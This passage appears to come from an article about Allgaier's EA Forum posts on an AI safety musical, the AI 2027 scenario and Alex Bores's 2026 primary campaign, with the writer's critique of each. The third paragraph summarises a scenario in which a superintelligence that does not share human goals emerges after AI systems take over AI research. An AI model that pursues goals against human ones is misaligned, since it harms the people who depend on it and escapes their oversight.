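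On the same site, in March 2025, Allgaier praised *Out of This Box*, a musical about AI safety that its makers had started with about €3,000. He wrote that "rational arguments alone won't do, for most people" and that there were barely any stories to engage them emotionally. He hoped Netflix might one day turn the musical into a series. He also suggested that donors could cover the financial risk and get their money back if enough tickets sold. That September he announced a party before a performance.

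Cinemas have shown films about dangerous machines for decades, so the shortage Allgaier describes can only be of stories that reflect AI safety researchers' concerns. He offered no evidence that such stories change minds, and a musical announced on the EA Forum may mostly reach people who are already convinced. Europe 2031 supports his case better, because it is a story about AI policy that attracted attention from national newspapers and then filled a hall in Berlin.

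Two weeks after praising the musical, Allgaier shared *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI systems take over most AI research and a superintelligence that does not share human goals emerges by the end of 2027. He called it the best-researched report he knew on a plausible scenario of this kind, recommended it for newcomers and sceptics, and asked for good critiques. One reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against such short timelines. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

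Allgaier has also commented on the campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who supports AI regulation and who narrowly lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, by 35% to 39%. Before the vote, Allgaier found the campaign promising and recommended it to a voter in the district. Afterward, he noted that a group opposed to AI regulation had spent $8 million against Bores, which apparently led other groups to spend $19 million for him. About 100,000 votes were cast, so the combined spending came to about $270 per vote. Allgaier asked whether the result changed anyone's mind about donating to such candidates, but didn't give his own answer.

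The $270 figure is a poor guide to that question because it divides both sides' spending by all the votes, including those of people who would have voted the same way without any advertising. A donor needs to know how many votes an extra dollar would change. The margin was only about 4,000 votes, so a little more money might have been enough, but by Allgaier's figures the groups supporting Bores had already outspent the one opposing him by more than two to one.
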